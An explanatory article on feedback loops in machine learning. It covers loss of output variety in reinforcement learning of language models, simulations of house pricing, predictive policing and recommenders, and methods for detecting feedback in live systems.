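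Suppose a model solves some type of problem 20 per cent of the time and writes eight independent answers to each one. At least one answer will be right in 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent, of cases, and training can reinforce it. If the model instead gives the same answer all eight times, it may still be right 20 per cent of the time, but no group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, so learning stops.

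Training itself reduces this variety. Suppose a model tries method A 60 per cent of the time and method B otherwise, and that A works in 90 per cent of cases and B in 80. If each round multiplies a method's share by its success rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent, A's share reaches 83 per cent after ten rounds and 94 per cent after 20. The model then rarely tries B, even on problems that only B can solve.

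Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Without countermeasures, entropy fell sharply early in training, and performance then levelled off. They summarised the relationship as

score = b − a × e^H,

where H is the entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each case. Once H reaches zero, the score can't rise above b − a. Their remedy limits the updates to the words that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

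The loss may not show in ordinary tests, which often allow a model only one attempt per problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. Training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and less likely to produce rarer ones.

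This outcome isn't inevitable. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks. They penalized it for moving away from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a recent version of the model being trained. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

Preference training can also amplify a trait before variety falls. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a text. In the continued DPO runs, the branching factor first rose along with the lucky trait, and it dropped sharply only in the three runs where coherence collapsed. A developer who watched only for shrinking variety would have missed the amplification in the early cycles.

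## Which algorithms and uses are most susceptible?

Whether a feedback loop develops, and how strong it becomes, depends on the algorithm and on how people use it. Simulations that run different algorithms in the same loop allow the clearest comparisons, because the researcher can change one thing at a time.

### Two algorithms for house prices

*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a website that estimates house prices and learns from later sales. It compares two algorithms using housing data from Boston. Ridge regression fits a linear formula to the data and keeps its coefficients small, which gives it high bias and low variance. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They can fit complicated patterns, so they have low bias and high variance.

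The simulation starts with 30 per cent of the records. At each step a buyer arrives, the new sale joins the data and the oldest record drops out. With probability p, the buyer follows the website's estimate, and the program draws a price at random around it, with a variance of s times the model's mean squared error. Otherwise, the program uses the price from the original data. Khritankov calls s "adherence", although a lower value means that buyers stay closer to the estimate. The model retrains at regular intervals, for example after every 20 sales.

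Khritankov measured fit with R², which compares predictions with recorded prices that the model hasn't trained on and equals 1 when they match exactly. When enough buyers followed the estimates closely, R² rose towards 1 for both algorithms. Ridge regression started with a lower score but overtook the trees after several rounds. With p at 0.75, R² came close to 1 for ridge regression when s was below 1.25, and for the trees when s was below 0.5. With p below 0.5, R² sometimes stayed short of 1 or fell, because the buyers' random deviations added noise to the data.

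R² rises because sale prices move toward the model's predictions, not because the model improves. Suppose three homes are worth $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, and a model values them at $250,000, $300,000 and $350,000. Its R² against the true values is 0.75. If buyers pay exactly the predicted prices, its R² against the sale prices is 1. The model is still wrong by $50,000 on two of the homes, and retraining it on these sales would produce the same valuations.

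A rough calculation suggests why ridge regression reached a high R² more easily. Suppose every buyer follows the estimate, and the model's mean squared error is v. The new prices then vary around the estimates with variance s × v. A low-variance algorithm recovers the old estimates almost exactly from these prices, so its next error is about s × v, which shrinks each round if s is below 1. A high-variance algorithm also learns some of the random variation. If this doubles its error to 2 × s × v, the error shrinks only if s is below 0.5. The calculation ignores buyers who don't follow the estimate, and it can't explain why ridge regression tolerated values of s slightly above 1.

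Lower variance therefore made this loop stronger, whereas in the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, the most flexible network deteriorated fastest. The results may differ because the hospital models had to copy a new pattern, formed by the false death labels, while the house prices followed a linear formula that ridge regression could already reproduce. Khritankov compared predictions only with the current data, so his results don't show which algorithm ended up further from the original prices.

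On average, prices in this simulation follow the formula Malik and Manzoor used for Zillow, with p replacing reliance as the gain. At p = 0.75, a bias that recurred every round would settle at four times its original size. Malik and Manzoor's estimates of real buyers' reliance were all below 0.75.

Khritankov suggests that developers check for a loop whenever a system learns from the same people who rely on its predictions, especially if p could exceed 0.5 and s could be below 1. These thresholds come from a single small simulation, so they are rules of thumb. Khritankov later derived conditions for a loop from the same two quantities and tested them in further simulations (*Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, 2023).

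### Errors that vanish and errors that spread

Khritankov also proposed a general condition for a feedback loop, as a conjecture. Let T be one step of using the system, which turns one dataset into the next, and let R(x) be the model's measured performance on dataset x. He conjectured that a positive feedback loop exists if, for any two datasets x and y,

distance between R(T(x)) and R(T(y)) ≤ A × distance between R(x) and R(y),

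where A is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a model scores 0.6 on one dataset and 0.8 on another, and A is 0.5. After one step the scores differ by at most 0.1, and after two by at most 0.05. Wherever the system starts, its score approaches the same value.

A system can meet this condition as stated without any feedback. For example, one that replaced all its data at each step with a huge fresh sample would reach the same score from any starting point, even though its outputs never affected its data. A system can also meet the condition whether its final score is perfect or poor.

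Veprikov and colleagues, who include Khritankov, examined the conjecture through their model of the residuals. Let fₜ be the probability density of the residuals after t steps. Their main theorem assumes that this density always stays below a curve of fixed shape that a scale factor ψₜ stretches or squeezes:

fₜ(x) ≤ ψₜ × |g(ψₜx)|,

where the area under |g| is finite. A ψₜ that grows without limit narrows the curve around zero, so the residuals vanish, while a ψₜ that falls to zero flattens it, so they spread without bound. They also prove that the variance of the residuals shrinks at least as fast as 1/ψₜ², so a scale factor of 10 leaves at most a hundredth of the original variance.

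When the residuals vanish, measured performance becomes perfect, so the paper concludes that the conjecture holds in this case. It doesn't prove that the condition produces a loop in other cases.

In simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, the residuals spread instead of shrinking when everyone followed the predictions very loosely (p = 1, s = 3). They stayed about the same with p = 0.1 and s = 0.9. The typical residual rose or fell for almost every other combination, which the researchers take as support for applying the theorem in practice.

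But a fall needn't continue all the way to zero. If some people ignore the predictions, then approximately

next variance = p × s × current variance + (1 − p) × original variance.

With p = 0.75 and s = 0.3, the variance levels off at 32 per cent of its original value. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, it stays at 99 per cent, which fits the simulation. By this calculation, fresh data prevent the residuals from vanishing and, as long as p × s is below 1, from spreading without bound.

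### The same patrols under two algorithms

*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, compares algorithms for allocating police patrols between two districts of an imaginary city. A simple probabilistic model divides patrols in proportion to each district's recorded crimes. Naive Bayes, a standard machine-learning classifier, estimates how likely each outcome is by treating every input as a separate piece of evidence.

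| True crime rates and starting patrols | Patrols in proportion to records | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal crime, patrols split 20 to 80 | The split stays at 20 to 80 | The second district gets every patrol after about 40 weeks |
| Equal crime, patrols split evenly | No runaway loop | One district gets every patrol, after 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in another |
| Unequal crime, few or no reports from residents | Runaway loop | Runaway loop |

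When the two districts started even, naive Bayes sent all patrols to the first district in five of ten runs and to the second in the other five, so the outcome depended on chance. Logistic regression behaved similarly. The proportional rule was safer only when the true crime rates were equal. When the rates differed and residents reported few crimes, it also produced a runaway feedback loop, as in the urn model.

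This comparison is good evidence that the algorithm matters, because everything else in the loop stayed the same. With equal crime rates, the proportional rule has a gain of 1 and keeps its initial split. Naive Bayes must have a gain above 1, which means it amplifies differences between the districts. FRA attributes this amplification to overfitting to chance patterns in the data.

Overconfidence could produce the same result even in a simple model. If two inputs contain the same information, naive Bayes counts it twice, which squares the odds. A 53 per cent share then becomes 56 per cent, twice as far from an even split. FRA didn't test this explanation, so its results don't show that flexible algorithms are more dangerous than simple ones.

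A second simulation covered 25 neighbourhoods and used a model based on earthquake aftershocks. Most patrols went to the five neighbourhoods with the highest predictions. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five started with more recorded crime. After a year, the predictions had risen for those five and fallen for the others. As in the urn model, bias also developed from an unbiased start. When the historical records matched the true rates exactly in another run, the model still came to overestimate crime in the neighbourhoods with the highest predictions.

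FRA found that correcting the historical data did little on its own. Limiting extreme allocations of patrols, which it calls regularisation, had some success. For example, if police moved every split halfway back towards 50 to 50, a gain of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. But if one district really had 80 per cent of the crime, the same rule would hold its share of patrols at no more than 65 per cent. The limit lowers the gain but introduces a new bias, so its strength has to be chosen carefully.

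Crime reports from residents also helped when people in both districts were equally likely to report crimes. If true crime was nearly equal but residents of one district were more than twice as likely to report it, the district with slightly less crime could get most of the patrols. The simulations left out human judgement, and real police might notice and correct such a drift.

### Hot spots from random crime

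In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested whether PredPol's algorithm could create a feedback loop without biased data. This was the simulation in which hot spots formed within 48 days. The algorithm assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. This "near repeat" theory has some support for burglary, but the researchers gave the algorithm crimes that occurred completely at random across a grid of 1,600 cells.

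Police recorded at least a fixed share of crimes in every cell, and a larger share in cells where the model predicted more crime. At first, some cells had more records than others only by chance, and the model predicted more crime in those cells. A feedback loop was visible by day 10, and the cells later separated into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one.

Chance can easily start a feedback loop. In one calculation, there were 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, and police recorded 20 per cent of them without extra patrols. The average cell therefore had two recorded crimes a day, but about one cell in seven would have at least four by chance.

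The biased loop that Chapman and colleagues found needed both the algorithm and a strong effect of patrols on the records. No hot spots formed when patrols had no effect on the records, and the two groups of cells did not appear when police already recorded many crimes everywhere and patrols added few. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the choice of model can create a biased loop on its own. Chapman and colleagues also didn't run another algorithm in the same loop, so they can't show how much the aftershock assumption contributed.

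They then tried crime levels modelled on data from Kent in England. The loop was weaker because there were so few crimes per cell, but the recorded crimes also had little relation to the true ones. They consider this result inconclusive about feedback, and a sign that the algorithm performs poorly in places unlike those it was designed for.

### Noise and resets in a recommender

A recommender can keep its feedback loop going because people's interests change in response to what they see. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated one user whose interest in each item was a number. At zero, the user clicked half the time, and higher values made a click more likely. Each click raised interest in that item by a random amount between 0 and 0.01. If the user saw the item and didn't click, interest fell by a random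 amount in the same range. Interest in items that weren't shown stayed the same.

They compared four ways of choosing items:

- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item from its past results and picks the highest
- an ε-greedy rule, which usually picks the items with the best record but sometimes picks at random
- an "optimal" rule, which knows the user's true interests
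- a rule that always picks at random.

Khritankov and Pilkevich then added random noise with an average of zero to the user's interest. This slowed the loop but didn't stop it under any of the four rules. The noise pulls the click rate towards one half but doesn't reverse the direction in which interest changes. For example, a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73 per cent of the time. If noise shifts that interest by anything from −3 to 3, the average click rate falls to 65 per cent. Clicks still outnumber non-clicks, so interest keeps rising, but about a third more slowly.

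Occasional resets did limit the loop. In this version, a user sometimes lost an interest and returned to a random starting level, or part of the way there. The formula for the limit is simplest for complete resets. If a reset happens with probability q at each step, expected interest stays below

0.005 × (1/q − 1),

where 0.005 is the average size of a change. A 1 per cent chance of a reset gives a limit of about 0.5, at which the user clicks 62 per cent of the time. With a 0.1 per cent chance, the limit is about 5, at which the user almost always clicks.

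Resetting the user's interests works because it lowers the gain. When interest is close to zero, each showing multiplies it by about 1.0025 on average. A 1 per cent chance of a reset reduces this factor to about 0.9925, so a small interest tends to fade instead of growing. Restarting the model, which slowed the amplification of traits in language models, would not change the user's interests.

Whether the random rule creates a feedback loop also depends on the definition. Khritankov and Pilkevich count any unlimited growth in interests as a feedback loop, and interests did grow under the random rule, though much more slowly. But that rule learns nothing, so the user's changed interests never affect its later choices, and there is no loop in the sense of a model influencing its own training. A rule that learns from clicks does respond to the changed interests, by showing the favoured items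 more often.

### Testing a live system

A simulation can suggest that a loop is possible, but a developer also needs to know whether one exists in the real system. FRA recommends assessing algorithms before deployment and regularly afterwards.

The easiest check is to monitor measured accuracy, but it can mislead whether accuracy rises or falls. An alarm that responds only to growing errors will miss a loop in which the data move towards the predictions. Khritankov instead proposes that the developer run a simple, low-variance model alongside the main one and treat a steady improvement in the simple model's score as a warning. This would miss a loop that makes errors grow, and could raise a false alarm if the task had become easier for an unrelated reason.

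### Small random changes to predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, by Stefan Wager and colleagues, defines feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the prediction it would have made if it had published nothing. Switching the model off would reveal this difference directly, but other software often depends on the predictions, so the paper's method adds random noise instead.

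The test needs many predictions, because the added noise is small compared with ordinary variation. In the simplest case, the typical error in the estimated strength of feedback is

ordinary variation / (added noise × √n),

where n is the number of predictions and both kinds of variation are standard deviations. With ordinary variation of 0.5, added noise of 0.1 and 100,000 predictions, the typical error is 0.016. A developer could then detect a feedback strength of 0.05, but would probably miss 0.01. Using today's prediction to account for part of tomorrow's makes the estimate more precise.

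Wager and colleagues tried an extended version of the method, which allows for curves and jumps, on a search engine's classifier. They used about half a dozen artificial rules to add feedback to historical records, so they knew what the method should find. It recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. This was a demanding test of the statistics, but it didn't use live feedback.

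The method can't detect an effect that is the same whatever the prediction. In the chess example, if publishing any forecast at all attracted three extra players, changing the forecast slightly would never reveal them. The method also measures effects only one period ahead, so it can miss slow ones.

Giving each case its own noise also causes a problem when the model is retrained. A house-price model learns from many similar homes at once, so separate random changes to their valuations would mostly cancel out before reaching the next model. To measure the gain across a retraining, a developer would need to give whole groups of similar cases the same random change, such as all homes in a randomly chosen district, which would leave fewer independent comparisons.

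### The CheckerBoard detector

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that replaces some of a model's predictions. Suppose a music site predicts from a track's tempo whether listeners will like it. For one period, the detector labels all fast tracks "liked" and all slow ones "disliked", regardless of what the model would have predicted. It then swaps the labels each period. With several tempo bands, a chart of the labels over time looks like a checkerboard.

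During each period, the detector measures whether tracks of each kind become more or less common. If fast tracks become more common when the site labels them "liked" and less common when it labels them "disliked", the labels are probably influencing what musicians upload. A trend with another cause, such as a fashion for fast music, would usually continue when the labels are swapped. The detector uses a statistical test to compare the changes under correct and incorrect labels.

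On artificial data, longer periods made weak feedback easier to detect. False alarms occurred in 0 to 20 per cent of runs without feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but 20 per cent is far more than the statistical test's threshold of 1 per cent would normally allow.

The detector had three main blind spots:

- It missed loops that had already settled, because the data no longer change at a fixed point.
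- It became unreliable when unrelated sudden changes came more often than the label swaps.
- It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17 per cent of cases belonged to the rarer class.

Detection also worked less well when the ordinary model handled more of the cases. If that model caused feedback itself, detection declined noticeably once the model handled a quarter of the cases.

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared it with two standard detectors of changing data. ADWIN, which tracks the distribution of the data, detected all but the weakest feedback but can't distinguish feedback from other changes. DDM, which detects increases in the error rate, missed every loop because feedback often made the predictions more accurate.

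No one has yet tested the CheckerBoard detector on real feedback. Its biggest practical drawback is that it requires deliberate mistakes. A music site might accept that, but a hospital couldn't give patients false diagnoses to test for feedback.

### Cases the model never touched

A developer can also prevent the model from affecting some cases. The bank could decide a random 1 per cent of applications without the model, and the chess site could withhold some of its forecasts. Comparing these cases with the rest shows the total effect of using the model, including any effect that is the same whatever the model predicts, which small changes to predictions would not reveal. To measure the effect on training, the developer can train one successor on each set of cases and compare the successors' predictions for the same inputs.

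A small comparison group can hide a real effect. If the bank makes 10,000 loans a month and 100 of them come from the comparison group, a default rate of 10 per cent in that group has a typical error of 3 percentage points. The bank would probably overlook a difference of 2 points in any one month. With 2,500 loans in the comparison group, the typical error falls to 0.6 points.

The comparison also fails if the model affects the untouched cases indirectly. If Zillow hid its valuations of some homes, buyers might still look at what neighbouring homes sold for, and those prices would reflect published valuations. The model would then have some influence on both groups, and the difference between them would understate its effect. Text from before 2022 is almost free of language models' influence, but it becomes less useful as the language and the world change.

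### The properties that matter most

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier experiments. Most of the evidence comes from proofs and simulations. The main exception is the evidence on users' trust, where the Zillow study measured how real buyers and sellers responded.

| Property | Effect on bias, variance or gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of output: best guesses instead of samples | Adds a bias every round, and can push the gain above 1 when two answers are almost equally likely | Strong: follows from the arithmetic, and experiments with generated text agree |
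| Regularisation | Lowers variance. Adds a bias towards the average when a model learns from its own predictions. Limits on extreme decisions lower the gain | Mixed: proofs show how the bias builds up, while the policing simulations found some benefit |
| Overfitting | Can reduce the bias a model adds, but raises the gain for errors already in the data. Flexible models also tend to have higher variance | Mixed: it stabilised one language model, while flexible networks did worse in a hospital simulation |
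| Greedy choice of the best-looking option | Turns random error into lasting bias. An error about a rejected option has a gain of 1, because no new data correct it | Strong: proofs and several simulations agree |
| Users' trust | Raises the gain, because more of each prediction's error enters the data | Moderate to strong: estimates from house sales, supported by simulations of hospitals and prices |
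| Share of fresh data | A larger share lowers the gain, and so limits the build-up of both bias and variance | Strong: proofs, and experiments with image and language models. Fresh data can still have a bias of their own |
| Restarting from the initial model instead of continuing from the latest one | Lowers the gain, by about 1 in a simple model of preference training. Makes little difference when a model only imitates text with an implanted trait | Moderate: controlled experiments with language models, but none on a deployed system |
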